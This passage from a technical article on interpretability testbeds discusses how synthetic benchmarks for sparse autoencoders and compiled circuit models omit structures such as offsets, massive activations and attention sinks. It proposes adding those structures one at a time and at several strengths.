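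The synthetic results also depend on the generator's settings. Among the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and true quality rose to 0.90 when feature sizes varied more, and fell to −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. These estimates are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, but they suggest that a modest change to a testbed can change whether a score appears to track true quality.

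A different generator also changed the ranking of SAE designs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally frequent, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. With more realistic, uneven frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, even though all four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

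Matryoshka SAEs were the best design tested on SynthSAEBench, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK there. Crowding may explain much of the Matryoshka SAEs' failure in the second test, where the formula given earlier puts a typical feature's similarity with its closest neighbour at about 0.4. Neither generator includes normalization, massive activations or attention sinks, so two clean testbeds can give conflicting results even when both lack these structures.

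### Adding the missing structure

Few testbeds deliberately include the structures that toy and compiled models usually leave out. There are exceptions: InterpBench's indirect-object model has a form of LayerNorm, and Simon and colleagues built toy data with an adjustable offset. Researchers can also start from a real model and remove one structure, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* did with normalization in GPT-2.

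Researchers could learn more by adding structures to an existing testbed one at a time, following the five steps in the table. Simon and colleagues have carried out all five for offsets, though on small toy data rather than a standard benchmark.

| Step | Offsets | Other structures |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the structure in the target model | done in 454 layers of 19 models | done for several models |
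| Add it to a testbed at several strengths | done on toy data | proposal |
| Rerun the method unchanged | done | proposal |
| Apply the correction and rerun | done with mean-centring | proposal |
| Confirm the result on the target model | done on ESM3 and AlphaFold3 | done for some corrections |

The first step requires a separate measurement for each structure. The measurements include $\gamma$ for offsets, the largest vector lengths for massive activations, the sink rate, the share of tokens on which each latent is active, and the gap between direct effect and direct logit attribution.

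As the last step in testing offsets, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of ESM3 with $\gamma$ of about 8. About 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring. The toy data had predicted this benefit of centring.

For SynthSAEBench-16k, the additions could look like this (all are proposals):

- **Offset:** Lengthen the constant bias vector from 0.5 to about 140. This raises $\gamma$ to about 5 without changing which features are active.
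- **Massive activations:** In one sample out of 1,024, add a nearly constant vector of length 2,600, concentrated in two dimensions. This vector is about 94 times as long as a typical sample, as at the first token of LLaMA2-7B, and accounts for about 89% of the total squared length.
- **Position:** Generate samples in sequences and add the average position vectors measured in the target model.
- **Dense signals:** Add a few signed features that are present in every sample, and score opposite latents as a pair so that a correct solution isn't penalized.

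Circuit testbeds need different changes. Researchers could retrain the InterpBench models with normalization switched on and compare direct logit attribution with direct effects.

Tracr's BOS token already works like an attention sink, but Tracr's attention is far more saturated than a language model's. Multiplying attention scores by 23 instead of 100 would reduce the saturation. When a program selects nothing, BOS would then score 11.5 and every other token 0, so BOS would receive 99% of the attention in a text with 1,000 other tokens. The annotations would no longer be exact, because the other 1% would go to tokens that the program didn't select, but gradient methods would be tested on a sink of realistic strength.

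Testing several strengths is more useful than testing only the target model's value because it shows the margin for error. If the target layer has $\gamma=2$ and an SAE works up to $\gamma=10$, the margin is large. If the SAE fails at $\gamma=3$, a small error in measuring the layer's $\gamma$ could change the conclusion.

Results are hard to confirm on the target model when the available scores are too lenient. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for language models with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a milder version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on automatic descriptions (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing individual facts (0.73 against 0.72).

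The milder version still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so it can learn a lot. The fully fixed versions did much worse on reconstruction. For one design, a fixed decoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. If a corrected SAE scores no better than these baselines, its score is weak evidence that the correction helped it find the model's features.

### Interactions between structures

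Adding structures one at a time will miss problems that arise only when several structures occur together. The seven structures compared at the start form 21 pairs, so testing every pair at several strengths would take far more runs than testing each structure alone.

The offset and massive activations proposed for SynthSAEBench show how structures can interact. With the offset alone, $\gamma$ is $140/28=5$. Adding the massive vector to one sample in 1,024 increases the length of the standard-deviation vector from 28 to about 86, which lowers $\gamma$ to about 1.6, even though the other 1,023 samples and their offset are unchanged. A researcher who matched the raw $\gamma$ of a language model could therefore give the testbed the wrong offset. Normalizing each sample before computing $\gamma$, as Simon and colleagues do, largely avoids this error.

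Corrections can also interfere with each other. In the DNA model Evo1, centring left about 58% of latents dead after training because of the low-rank activations described earlier. In ESM3, normalizing each activation vector reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the resulting SAE matched fewer biological concepts than one trained without correction. Normalization would still have passed a testbed that only measured dead latents.

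Matching a structure's size and frequency also doesn't reproduce what it does in a model. In synthetic data, no later layer uses the massive vector, so a filter that discards it appears harmless. Zeroing the massive activations ruins LLaMA2-7B but not OPT-6.7B. A generator could match either model's statistics, but its data would not show whether removing the vector harms the model.
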